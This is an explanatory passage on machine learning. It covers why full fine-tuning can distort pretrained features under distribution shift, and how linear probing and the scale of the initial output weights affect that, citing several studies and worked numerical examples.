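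Full fine-tuning changes both the output weight and the feature's weight on x₁. If the output weight starts at zero and the steps are very small, the difference between the two weights' squares stays at −0.5, as in the a² − b² example. Training ends with an output weight of 0.88 and a weight of 1.13 on x₁, whose product is 1. The weight on x₂ is still 0.71, so the network predicts 0.62 instead of 1 for the input (0, 1). For the same input, it predicts 0.66 if the output weight starts at 0.5 and 2.1 if it starts at 3. The prediction is correct only if the output weight starts at 1.41.

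Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that, in two-layer linear networks with perfect pretrained features, fine-tuning from random output weights leaves a nonzero error on shifted data at every point in training. The result holds for Gaussian initial weights of any variance, and their lower bound on the error also applies when the output weights start at zero. The bound depends on how well the initial output weights match the pretrained features, so making them smaller doesn't eliminate the error.

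Their measurements support part of this explanation. On one dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning changed the network's features more for ordinary test images than for shifted ones, as predicted, but only by about 13%. Linear probing before fine-tuning made both changes nearly 20 times smaller.

Later evidence doesn't always favour linear probing. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven methods across six training domains. Linear probing had the lowest accuracy on shifted data, at 61%, and full fine-tuning had the highest, at 73%. The quality of the pretrained features and the size of the shifts may explain the disagreement, since Kumar and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can do better when the features are weaker or the shift is small.

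In *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, Tomihari and Sato (2024) found that linear probing makes the output weights much larger, which helps keep the features from changing during later fine-tuning. This is presumably because a small change in the features then has a large effect on the scores. The larger weights can also make the network's predicted probabilities less accurate, though rescaling the scores afterwards corrects this.

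A small random output layer can help for a different reason. In the theory of Anguita and colleagues, fine-tuning favours pretrained features less when the output weights start at a larger value γ. With γ = 0, as assumed earlier, the penalty for unused features is 13 times the penalty for pretrained ones. This ratio falls to 2.6 with γ = 1 and to 1.2 with γ = 3, where pretraining has little influence.

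Anguita and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 on 98 of the CIFAR-100 classes and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating the experiment with 50 random choices of classes. Scaling down the output layer's weights before fine-tuning improved accuracy at intermediate training set sizes. They measured accuracy on ordinary test images of the two new classes, so it remains unknown whether smaller output weights also help on shifted data.
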